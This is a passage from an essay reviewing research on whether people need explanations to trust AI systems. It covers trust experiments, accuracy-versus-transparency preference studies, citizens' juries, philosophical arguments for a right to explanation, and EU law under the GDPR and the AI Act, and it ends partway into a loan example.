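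Learning the outcomes raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, while the charts raised it by about 0.09 to 0.15. Only one of the four estimates for the charts was statistically significant, and that result depended on how the researchers handled predictions that were already close to the AI's. The researchers conclude that explanations had no robust effect on trust. But all four estimates were positive, so a small effect is still likely.

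People who learned the outcomes had better evidence for trusting the AI, but they didn't always use that evidence well. The share of predictions that went further than the AI's advice rose from about 8 to 21 per cent, and the share that moved in the opposite direction rose from about 3 to 7 per cent. After the AI had misled people about one couple, they often went against it on later ones. The AI was right about 79 per cent of the time, so anyone who followed it for ten couples should have expected about two mistakes. Knowing the outcomes clearly improved participants' accuracy in only one of the two experiments, and the charts didn't clearly improve it in either.

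### Explanations with no content

People might trust an AI more just because it offers something that looks like an explanation. In a psychology experiment from the 1970s, people let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier more often if she gave a reason, even if the reason was only that she had to make copies. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea with 30 people using an app that recommended meals. Ten saw no explanations. Another ten saw empty ones, such as a note that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read that the app would use their details to calculate calories and nutritional values.

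All of them chose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad.

| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

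The empty explanations raised trust almost as much as the real ones, and at least as many people felt they had understood after reading them. But the groups were very small, and every participant had a background in information technology. Both kinds of explanation also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result, which may have persuaded people by itself.

Later experiments with misleading explanations have produced conflicting results. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some received AI advice with "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but did not match how the AI had reached its prediction. They were less likely to follow the advice than people who received no explanation. Most participants have opinions about pop songs, and the researchers found that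 they tended to stick to their intuitions.

Explanations did increase trust in one study where people couldn't easily tell whether an unreliable system was right. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) tested 162 people, and those who saw potentially misleading explanations trusted the system significantly more than those who saw only its predictions. A bad explanation may therefore be most persuasive to people who can't check the answer, which is often true of patients and of people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject.

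### Do people understand their doctors?

People who feel they don't understand a medical AI system often compare it with a doctor, whom they think they do understand. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge tested this comparison in five experiments with 2,699 people. They found that people overestimate how well they understand medical decisions made by humans. This illusion and the sense that algorithms are a black box together make people more reluctant to use medical AI.

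Psychologists usually expose this kind of illusion by asking people to rate their understanding of a process, explain it and then rate their understanding again. Someone may feel sure she knows how a doctor recognises skin cancer until she has to write it down. She may know that the doctor looks at the mole's shape and colour, but not how the doctor weighs one against the other.

After a brief intervention to make the decisions easier to understand, people were almost as willing to use an algorithm as a doctor. Without the intervention, they rated their understanding of the algorithm 1.10 points lower than their understanding of the doctor on a seven-point scale, and were 0.57 points less willing to use the algorithm. With the intervention, the differences were 0.08 and 0.01 points. The intervention worked by changing how well people felt they understood the decisions, which may differ from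 how well they actually understood them.

These results support the view that people trust without clarity, since most patients trust doctors whose reasoning they couldn't describe. They also suggest that a *feeling* of understanding matters a good deal to trust, which would explain why a sentence that explains nothing can sometimes have the same effect as a real explanation. They don't show that a doctor and an algorithm deserve equal trust, because a patient can have real knowledge of her doctor's training and motives even if she only thinks she understands the diagnosis.

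### Better trust, or only more of it?

DARPA wanted soldiers to trust AI "appropriately", which means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. An explanation could make people trust AI more without making them better at telling the two apart. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 scans, and a doctor accepts 75 per cent of its right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. She accepts 60 right answers and rejects 10 wrong ones, so she is right about 70 scans. If an explanation raises both acceptance rates by ten percentage points, she will be right about 76, but only because the model is usually right. She will be no better at noticing when it is wrong. If the explanation instead raises her acceptance of right answers to 85 per cent and lowers her acceptance of wrong ones to 40 per cent, she will be right about 80.

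Better decisions are therefore weak evidence that people have learned when to trust a model. In any case, explanations have improved decisions very little. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories with the help of AI. The 7,706 participants received either AI advice alone or the same kind of advice with an explanation. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person without them about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if explanations had no effect.

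The advice itself helped much more. In a separate comparison, people who had both AI advice and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help.

Even the small gain from explanations may be an overestimate. Haag assessed each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or from excluding participants after the experiment began. The gain was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk. When Haag left them out, the average gain fell to 0.07, and its confidence interval just included zero. He found no significant difference between explanations that listed important features, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the result.

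Researchers may have tested mostly poor explanations, and better ones may improve understanding without improving trust. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021. Most gave shallow explanations, such as highlighting features of the input, and few adapted to the user's questions, although such interaction helped people most in understanding a system. In the trial by Xuan and colleagues, an assistant that corrected people's misunderstandings greatly improved their grasp of a credit model. But the people pricing apartments had a complete and faithful account of a very simple model, and it didn't help them decide when to ignore the model.

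### What happens with clinicians

Doctors know more about their subject than most participants in these experiments, so they might use explanations better. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke et al., 2024) reviewed ten studies of practising clinicians. Explanations raised trust in five of the studies. In another two, they could raise or lower it, depending on their form. Two studies found no effect, and one reached no clear conclusion.

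This evidence is thin. The studies had between two and 295 physicians each, and all had at least a moderate risk of bias. Some only asked doctors for their impressions. In one of them, 70 per cent of the pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, and about 10 per cent disagreed. That shows what they thought of the explanations, but people are often poor judges of what has influenced them.

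In two studies by Naiseh and colleagues, explanations sometimes lowered trust because they were complex or seemed irrelevant. Some doctors and pharmacists skipped long explanations, while others misunderstood them or used them only to confirm what they already thought. In the later study, 41 medical practitioners considered recommendations about chemotherapy. They were more inclined to accept a recommendation that came with an explanation, but the explanations didn't help them identify incorrect recommendations.

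A study of 223 doctors reading X-rays found nearly the opposite. Explanations in the form of marks on the image had no meaningful effect on doctors' confidence in their diagnoses, but doctors who were not radiologists diagnosed more accurately with them. Radiologists showed no clear benefit, perhaps because they already knew where to look. A mark can help a doctor find a suspicious spot and check it herself without giving her any insight into how the model works.

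### Confident answers from language models

Language models can easily produce explanations, which usually sound fluent whether or not the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the probability the model assigned to those answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The study used older models, but today's models can write long explanations at least as easily.

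Later work has had similar results. In the trial by Truss and colleagues, a language model's commentary on technical charts raised people's trust, though perhaps not their understanding. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes an MIT study in which people without medical training tended to defer to a language model's diagnostic advice even when it was wrong. Clinicians were more likely to catch the mistakes. They could compare the advice with what they already knew about the disease, without needing to know how the model had produced it.

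Steyvers and colleagues also made people's trust more accurate by wording the explanations to match the model's confidence, so that an uncertain answer sounded uncertain. People then judged the model's accuracy better and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. The new wording gave people evidence about how reliable each answer was, but no more clarity about how the model had reached it.

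That is much closer to warranted trust than a general rise in confidence is. Jacovi and colleagues count a user's trust as warranted only if it would change when the model became better or worse. People in these experiments often trusted or relied on systems they didn't understand, and explanations usually raised their trust a little. But an explanation that persuades because it is long, or simply because it is present, would raise trust in a bad model just as much.

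## What do people choose when clarity costs accuracy?

People in those experiments did not have to give up anything to get an explanation. Other researchers have asked people to choose between a more accurate system and one that is easier to explain. If nobody could trust a system without understanding it, people would reject the opaque one, however accurate it was.

### Putting a price on explanations

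*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first three, participants rated how important it was for various AI systems to be explainable in non-technical terms, even if the systems performed accurately. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "moderately important", ratings averaged about 3.7 in samples chosen to resemble the two countries' populations. In the first study, the typical rating was 5 for a system that reviews parole and 2 for one that organises photographs. Whether the AI made the decision itself or only advised a person made no clear difference to the ratings.

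Ratings were higher when the stakes were high and when the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines. Because these two conditions often occur together, the researchers varied them separately in different versions of five decisions. High stakes raised the rating by 0.85 points and scarcity by 0.49. In another study, they varied the system's accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent, and the ratings fell only slightly as accuracy rose.

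In the last two studies, participants had to trade explainability against accuracy. They moved a slider between a system that was completely accurate but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but "not at all accurate". On average they favoured accuracy, and they favoured it more strongly when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same situations in which people had rated explanations as most important.

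These results are compatible. A patient facing a dangerous operation has more reason than someone choosing a film to want both an explanation and the right answer. If the danger increases her need for the right answer more than her need for an explanation, she will rate explanations as more important than the person choosing a film does, and still be more willing to give them up for accuracy.

The preference for accuracy was modest, however, with the average position about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle of the slider (calculated from the published figures). In the larger study, 1,344 people each saw one combination of stakes and scarcity, and both had tiny effects (0.06 and 0.03 standard deviations). The slider also gave accuracy an advantage, because a system that is never accurate is useless however clear its explanations are.

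### Two citizens' juries

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave people much more time to think. In 2019 two juries of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each met for five days. The organisers chose jurors who roughly matched the English population in age, gender, ethnicity and education, and paid them £500. The jurors questioned expert witnesses, discussed four scenarios in small groups and then voted anonymously.

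The scenarios were diagnosing strokes, matching donor kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders to offer a rehabilitation programme instead of the usual court process. Each scenario offered the same three kinds of system. System A was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to finish. System B was as accurate as the expert, and people could see which facts mattered but not how. System C, a deep neural network, was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

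| Votes out of 36 | System A (full explanation) | System B (partial explanation) | System C (no explanation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Only one juror in the two healthcare scenarios chose the fully explained system, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people refuse whatever they can't understand. Even in criminal justice, eight jurors preferred the opaque system.

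Jurors favoured accuracy in healthcare because mistakes can kill patients or waste kidneys. They also noted that doctors don't usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke. One said of the kidney scenario, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In recruitment they cared less about accuracy, since they doubted that any job had one best candidate, and they thought an explanation would help rejected applicants improve. In criminal justice they worried that the data were biased or subjective. They wanted explanations so that people could challenge a decision and officers could discuss it with the offender. Some jurors, however, thought an AI system might correct the biases of individual officers.

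HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a summary of the project, adds that most jurors thought automated decisions need no explanation where people wouldn't usually explain their own. On this view, an AI system should meet the same standard of explanation as humans in the same job.

The choice of witnesses may partly explain the difference between the scenarios. In healthcare they included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other scenarios, jurors heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff, but not from people the systems would judge. Small groups can also reach different conclusions from the same material. On recruitment, the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, but 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose System B. The healthcare result is more reliable because both juries reached it by a wide margin.

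### The same choice in four fields

Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, offered a similar choice to 468 people recruited online. Each imagined choosing a system for an organisation to use. The options were 75 per cent accuracy with full transparency, 85 per cent with partial transparency, and 95 per cent with none. They randomly assigned each person to one of four fields: diagnosing an eye disease, hiring, credit scoring, or selecting offenders for rehabilitation.

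Overall, about a third of participants chose each system. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.88 times as high in medicine as in hiring or credit scoring, and 1.67 times as high as in criminal justice. In the researchers' statistical model, these odds correspond to roughly 43 per cent of participants choosing the opaque system in medicine, compared with 29 per cent in hiring.

As in the juries, people preferred accuracy in medicine, but far less strongly. This may be because an eye disease seems less urgent than a stroke, or because participants, unlike the jurors, hadn't spent days questioning witnesses, but the study can't show whether either difference mattered. The field was also a poor predictor of individual choices. Together with two other features of the task, it explained only about 4 per cent of the variation. People generally inclined to trust automated systems tended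 to choose accuracy, while those who enjoy exploring how technology works tended to choose transparency.

### Experiments in which explanation wins

*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) reports what looks like the opposite result from Denmark. The researchers asked 1,027 adults to choose 12 times among three medical AI systems, with the option of choosing none. The systems differed in six features, and the researchers used the choices to calculate how much weight people gave each one. Whether a physician was responsible for the final decision carried 46.8 per cent of the weight, the level of explanation 27.3 per cent, testing for discrimination 14.8 per cent, and performance only 6.6 per cent.

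These weights depend on the range of options respondents see. If house buyers see only houses priced between £200,000 and £205,000, they will seem not to care about price. The Danish respondents saw systems that explained nothing and systems that explained as much as a doctor, but every system performed at least as well as a doctor. Ploug and colleagues accept that including worse systems would probably have given performance more weight.

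In an American experiment reported in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 adults to choose between pairs of imaginary visits in which an AI system would diagnose a rash. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence added only 18.4 points. But if we leave out the systems that were worse than a general practitioner, as the Danish study did, the gain from the lowest remaining level of performance to the highest is only 13.4 points, and the clinician matters more than the AI's performance. Bracic and colleagues didn't vary the explanation, so we can't tell from their study how much it would have mattered by comparison.

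The Danish result is therefore best read as showing that people prefer an explanation to extra accuracy once an AI matches a doctor. But they didn't treat explanation as essential. The researchers' model gives each level of a feature a score, and a higher total means a more attractive combination. A system that explains nothing but leaves a physician responsible scores 1.06 for explanation and responsibility combined, while one that explains as much as a physician but is itself responsible for the decision scores −0.79. With everything else equal, the average respondent would choose the unexplained system with a doctor in charge.

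Some patients seem to treat clarity as a condition for relying on AI. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a dermatology survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which explainability carried slightly more weight than diagnostic accuracy (26.6 against 20.6 per cent). In the same survey, 41.6 per cent of patients said they would not rely on an AI system if neither they nor the clinician could trace how it reached its decisions. This is the best support in any of these studies for the claim that trust requires clarity. But these patients were a minority, and the wording leaves open the possibility that the clinician's understanding would be enough for them.

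Some other feature usually matters more to people than explanation. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 choice experiments, including the Danish one, that together covered 30 uses of AI in health care. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30. The rankings depend on the options each experiment offered, so this count is only a rough guide.

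### What the British surveys asked

In surveys, the general public seems to favour explanation even more strongly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 people in the United Kingdom, conducted with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024. In it, 8 per cent thought accuracy was more important than an explanation, while 62 per cent thought an explanation should always accompany a decision.

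The answer options explain much of this. In the earlier wave, Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), 4,010 people chose one of four statements:

- The most accurate decision matters more than an explanation (10 per cent).
- An explanation should be given in some circumstances, even at a cost in accuracy (26 per cent).
- An explanation should always be given, even at a cost in accuracy (22 per cent).
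- Humans, not computers, should always make the decisions and be able to explain them (31 per cent).

The question mentioned no particular field, so a juror who wanted accuracy for strokes and explanations in court would have had to choose "in some circumstances". The low figure for accuracy therefore doesn't conflict with the juries' votes. The 2023 report says that citizens' juries put explainability before accuracy, but in healthcare the jurors did the reverse. The statement about humans also combines a wish for reasons with an objection to computers making decisions at all. In 2024, 37 per cent of respondents chose that statement, more than half of the 62 per cent.

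The later survey found a difference between fields that resembles the one in the juries' votes. In the survey, 41 per cent of people were concerned about a lack of transparency when AI assessed cancer risk from a scan, compared with 54 per cent when it assessed loans or welfare claims.

### What a choice on paper can show

Participants in these studies all made choices about hypothetical situations. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that choice experiments can predict more than 93 per cent of real choices, but patients have little experience of choosing between medical AI systems, so their answers may be less stable. In practice, people may also be less willing to use opaque systems than their answers suggest. Nussberger and colleagues mention an experiment in which people avoided relying on a joke recommender that seemed opaque to them, even when they knew it was more accurate than humans.

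The researchers also told participants that explainable AI would be less accurate, which, as Rudin argues, is often untrue. Organisations can exploit this belief. Nussberger and colleagues describe officials who blamed a "very complex algorithm" after it put administrators ahead of frontline staff for Covid-19 vaccines. The algorithm was a fairly simple, hand-written formula. People who would accept an opaque system because it is more accurate haven't agreed to opacity that doesn't improve accuracy.

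A more serious limitation is that participants were told each system's accuracy as fact. Outside an experiment, someone has to establish that accuracy, and looking inside a model is one way to check whether it will hold in new settings. The neural network that read chest X-rays did much better at the hospitals that supplied its training data than elsewhere. Jurors who voted for System C didn't have to consider whether its accuracy would drop at their own hospital. The votes therefore show that many people don't insist on clarity once they know a system is reliable, but not what they would accept as proof of reliability.

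People's choice of system is useful but imperfect evidence of trust. The jurors had to pick one of three systems, so some may have picked the one they distrusted least. Hunsicker and colleagues gave half of their participants accuracy rates and the other half the equivalent error rates, such as 5 per cent instead of 95 per cent. The wording had no clear effect on which system people chose (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.58 to 1.14), but people who read accuracy rates trusted their chosen system more, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the study by Bracic and colleagues, by contrast, people chose a visit and also rated their trust in each diagnosis, and nearly everything that made a visit more attractive raised trust to a similar degree.

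### Why medicine might be different

Higher stakes can't fully explain why people put accuracy first in medicine. A wrong decision about an offender can also ruin lives, yet the jurors wanted more explanation there. Hunsicker and colleagues made all four of their scenarios high-risk, and participants still treated medicine differently.

The jurors' reasons suggest other differences. A stroke has a correct diagnosis that doctors can often confirm later, whereas "the best applicant" is partly a matter of opinion, so a claim of 95 per cent accuracy means less in hiring. A rejected applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, but a patient having a stroke needs treatment. People also expect reasons from a court more than from a radiologist, and they may doubt that they would understand the radiologist's. The data fit all of these explanations, and no study has varied these factors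 one at a time.

In the kidney scenario, the jurors may also have thought mostly of the patient who gets the organ, while in recruitment they may have thought of the applicant who is turned down. The lottery remark makes sense for a patient who gets a kidney. But a patient the system passed over is in much the same position as the rejected applicant, and might want to know why just as much.

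## Are people owed an explanation even if they would trust without one?

A patient may completely trust an AI system that passes her over for a kidney and still want to know why it did. If she has a right to know, the hospital has to give her reasons even if she would trust the system without them. Similarly, a defendant who fully trusts a judge still has the right to hear the reasons for the verdict. So even if trust doesn't require clarity, hospitals, banks and governments may be wrong to use systems whose decisions they can't explain.

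The philosopher Stefan Buijsman sorts the arguments for demanding explanations into two groups in *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026). In the outcome-based arguments, explanations matter because they lead to better decisions. In the procedural arguments, people have a claim to explanations even if the decisions would be just as good without them.

### Do explanations lead to better decisions?

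Those who think accuracy is enough usually argue that a more accurate system makes fewer mistakes. Buijsman replies that in high-stakes work a person usually makes the final decision, so what matters is how well the person and the system do together, and people may ignore good advice. In an experiment he cites, an AI system that was right 86 per cent of the time helped participants judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. When participants disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of cases.

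People may also stop paying attention. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those using a system that was 85 per cent accurate put in less effort and made worse choices than those using one that was 75 per cent accurate.

It is less clear that explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that most tests of current explanation methods have found little or no improvement. He blames the methods, since participants who saw the explanations were no better at predicting what the model would do and so probably hadn't understood it. The experiments on apartment prices count against this defence, because understanding the model didn't help people decide when to follow it.

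His best evidence comes from explanations that make an answer easier to check. In one study, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who got only answers relied on the chatbot more, and still did when its accuracy fell. But a worked solution to a puzzle is useful even if the chatbot found the answer in some other way, so the study supports giving reasons but not revealing how the chatbot reached its answer.

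Explanations can also help people correct mistakes after a decision. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, people could guess the cause from the moon's colour and shape. Subtler faults are harder to diagnose from outputs alone. A rejected applicant who accepts the facts in her file but disputes what the bank inferred from them needs to know the inference, which she can't learn from the model's error rate. Even so, Buijsman accepts that the argument from outcomes supports using an opaque system if it still produces better results despite all these difficulties.

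### Self-advocacy and legitimate power

The procedural arguments apply even when an opaque system gives better results. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from the idea that people have a right to something if they need it to protect an important interest from a serious threat and the burden of providing it is tolerable. The interest here is informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to look after her own interests when dealing with an institution. Someone who hopes to get a mortgage in two years needs to know now what lenders look for. If a lender then rejects her, she needs to know enough about the decision to get any mistake corrected.

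An explanation matters most from institutions that have power over people and are hard to avoid, such as welfare offices. Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to know how an institution's rules led to a decision and what is supposed to justify those rules. This requires much less than explaining the full decision pathway, but it is still hard to do for a neural network, because its developer may be unable to state any rules it follows.

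The political philosopher Seth Lazar focuses on power more than on individual interests. According to *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, a summary by his research group, MINT, he argues that people must be able to find out how those who govern them use their power, and to challenge it if necessary. Opaque systems may make this impossible. On his view, a government that used such a system would lack democratic legitimacy even if every decision were the best one available.

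An American policy illustrates Lazar's worry. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups, and would revoke the visas of those it identified. According to Zeynep Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, news outlets reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government didn't show the students the evidence against them or explain how it was using the tool. Even if the tool had been perfectly accurate, the public could not have judged what the government counted as support for terrorism.

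Pamuk doubts that explaining each decision to the person affected would solve this problem. She imagines a child-protection system that tells parents what they must change to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. The advice might be correct, and the parents would have little choice but to follow it. But they couldn't question it, and whoever decided which changes to suggest would gain power over the parents' lives.

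She proposes that governments instead justify the system as a whole, in terms the public can understand, using standards set through politics. Citizens could then debate whether the system distributes its benefits and burdens fairly. For this they need to know the system's aims and effects, which officials and testers can explain without understanding how it reaches its decisions. This kind of justification does less for a student who wants to know why she lost her visa, so it seems better as an addition to individual explanations than as a replacement.

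### Using opaque AI without giving it the decision

Buijsman accepts both groups of arguments, and argues that hospitals and companies must be able to explain the *decision* when the risk is high. They should therefore avoid systems whose output is nearly the same as the final decision, such as a model that recommends "reject" to an official who only has to agree. He doesn't conclude that they should ban opaque AI from high-risk decisions, because they can still use it in a role that leaves a person able to give the reasons.

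He gives three examples:

- **Sepsis.** An AI system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests most likely to reduce doctors' uncertainty. The doctors then base the diagnosis on test results they understand.
- **Breast cancer screening.** One radiologist and one AI system examine each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either finds a possible cancer, the patient has further tests.
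- **Insurance claims.** An AI system approves claims that score above a threshold. An employee assesses all the others without its help, so a person can explain every rejection.

This is a practical way to handle AI systems that can't be made transparent, because nobody has to understand the system to explain the decision. However, the person must decide independently. If the insurance employee knows that every claim on her desk is one the system did not approve, she may start out suspicious. The sepsis system could also do harm that no doctor can explain by failing to suggest the test that would have found the disease.

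The insurance arrangement also depends on the company being able to pay one valid claim without refusing another. When a system allocates something scarce, such as kidneys, jobs or university places, choosing one person means turning down someone else. If a hospital let an opaque system give out kidneys automatically and asked doctors to explain only the refusals, the doctors would have to tell the remaining patients that the kidneys had gone to others, for reasons nobody knew.

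### Is the demand a double standard?

John Zerilli and colleagues, quoted in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023), object that people often make up reasons for their decisions afterwards. If a loan officer's account of her own thinking is unreliable, it may be unfair to demand a faithful account from a machine.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply that some situations do call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. One reason to agree is that a single algorithm can make many more decisions than one person. A loan officer with an unconscious dislike of a certain accent affects only the customers she meets, but a bank may use the same model on every application, so a hidden fault in it can harm far more people.

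Another reply doesn't need a double standard. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. A judge's reasons are a justification, like the public justifications Koskinen asks of scientists, so an appeal court can assess them without knowing how the judge reached the verdict.

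If the same standard applied to AI, the applicant could demand a justification that somebody was willing to defend. The bank wouldn't have to describe the whole decision pathway, and Zerilli and colleagues have a good objection to demanding that much. But the justification must have some connection with the decision. The German loan consultants who invented reasons for an AI tool's rejections gave customers something that sounded like a justification, but a customer who disproved the invented reason would still not have got the loan.

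*No right to an explanation*, a philosophical article, makes the more sweeping claim that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. The right does have limits. Vredenburgh's own argument doesn't cover film recommendations, which a viewer can easily ignore. But even if a rejected applicant needs only a fair appeal, in serious cases that requires some explanation, because an appeal is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to dispute.

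### When opacity might save lives

The hardest objection to a right to explanation is that insisting on it could lead to deaths. Alex John London calls a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate medical models a "lethal prejudice". If an opaque model finds cancers that an explainable one would miss, patients may die if doctors are required to use the explainable one.

Hatherley and colleagues answer that an accurate model saves patients only if doctors act on its output. Suppose doctors would miss tumours in 100 patients without help. An opaque model flags 90 of them, but the doctors distrust it and act on only half of its warnings, so they treat 45 patients. A less accurate model flags 80, but the doctors can see what it has found, so they act on three quarters of its warnings and treat 60. These numbers are invented, but Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which people were more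 inclined to reject an algorithm's advice when the algorithm seemed opaque, even if following the advice would have given better results.

They add that developers must consider this reluctance even if it is only a prejudice, since an unused model helps nobody. That is true in the short term, but doctors might change their minds after seeing good results, as they did with drugs whose mechanism nobody understood. Hatherley and colleagues also doubt that opaque models are always more accurate, for the reasons Rudin gives.

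Hatherley and colleagues make a good argument against choosing a model by its accuracy alone. It doesn't show that the explainable model is better for patients, and they don't reject opaque models altogether. A randomised trial could compare how patients fare when doctors use each model. If more patients survived with the opaque one, that result would already reflect the doctors' reluctance, and they would have no remaining objection based on patients' health.

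The patient would still have a procedural claim, but in this case it seems weaker than the claim to survive. The doctor can still tell the patient what the model found, how often it is right and what the treatment involves, and the patient can refuse. The balance is different when one person bears the loss and another benefits. A prisoner kept in jail by an opaque system doesn't share in the safety that its accuracy is supposed to bring, so accuracy is a much weaker reason to deny him an explanation.

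### What EU data protection law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make them in some circumstances, for example when it needs them to enter into a contract with a customer. The customer can then give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. She also has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* describes the legal controversy over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

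The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled the main point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent also suggested her credit was very good. It refused to disclose more, claiming a trade secret.

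The phone company was the one that refused, but the law still covered Dun & Bradstreet's score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court had held that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. Without that rule, each company could have said the other was responsible.

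An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought the customer should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would receive the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year.

The Court of Justice held instead that a company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because the person couldn't use either to understand and contest the decision. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

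This rule is workable even if experts can't convey an AI's whole decision pathway to a layperson, because the law requires an account she can follow. A company that sent her the whole pathway would fail to meet its duty, since she couldn't understand it.

It is harder to apply the ruling to a system that nobody can fully understand. The court said that a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. But Dun & Bradstreet was keeping its method secret, and nobody had suggested that the method was beyond human understanding. If a bank used a neural network whose principles nobody knew, it could still calculate counterfactuals by rerunning the network with different inputs. It is unclear from the ruling whether these would always count as an explanation of the principles "actually applied". If they didn't, the bank would have to use a different model.

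The court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. Showing the information to a regulator or court helps with the Vienna court's worry that companies could otherwise give false explanations without anyone noticing, because the regulator or court can check an explanation even if the customer cannot.

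### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR provisions apply to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person takes on the basis of an AI system's output. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit assessment. It probably wouldn't cover the hospital's scan model, because the Act deals with medical devices in a different annex.

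Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when most of the Act took effect. In July 2026 lawmakers postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They left Article 86's start date unchanged but postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. For the systems on the list, those rules now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. As of December 2026, it is therefore unclear whether anyone can use the right.

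Another provision could further delay the right to an explanation under Article 86. Read literally, the amended Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) A bank that kept its credit model unchanged might therefore never have to give these explanations. For now, the GDPR gives a rejected applicant in the EU a much firmer basis for requesting one.

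### One refused loan and three remedies

Suppose a bank's neural network rejects a woman's loan application. She scored 52 and needed 60. Her file lists three missed payments, but they belong to a stranger with the same name.

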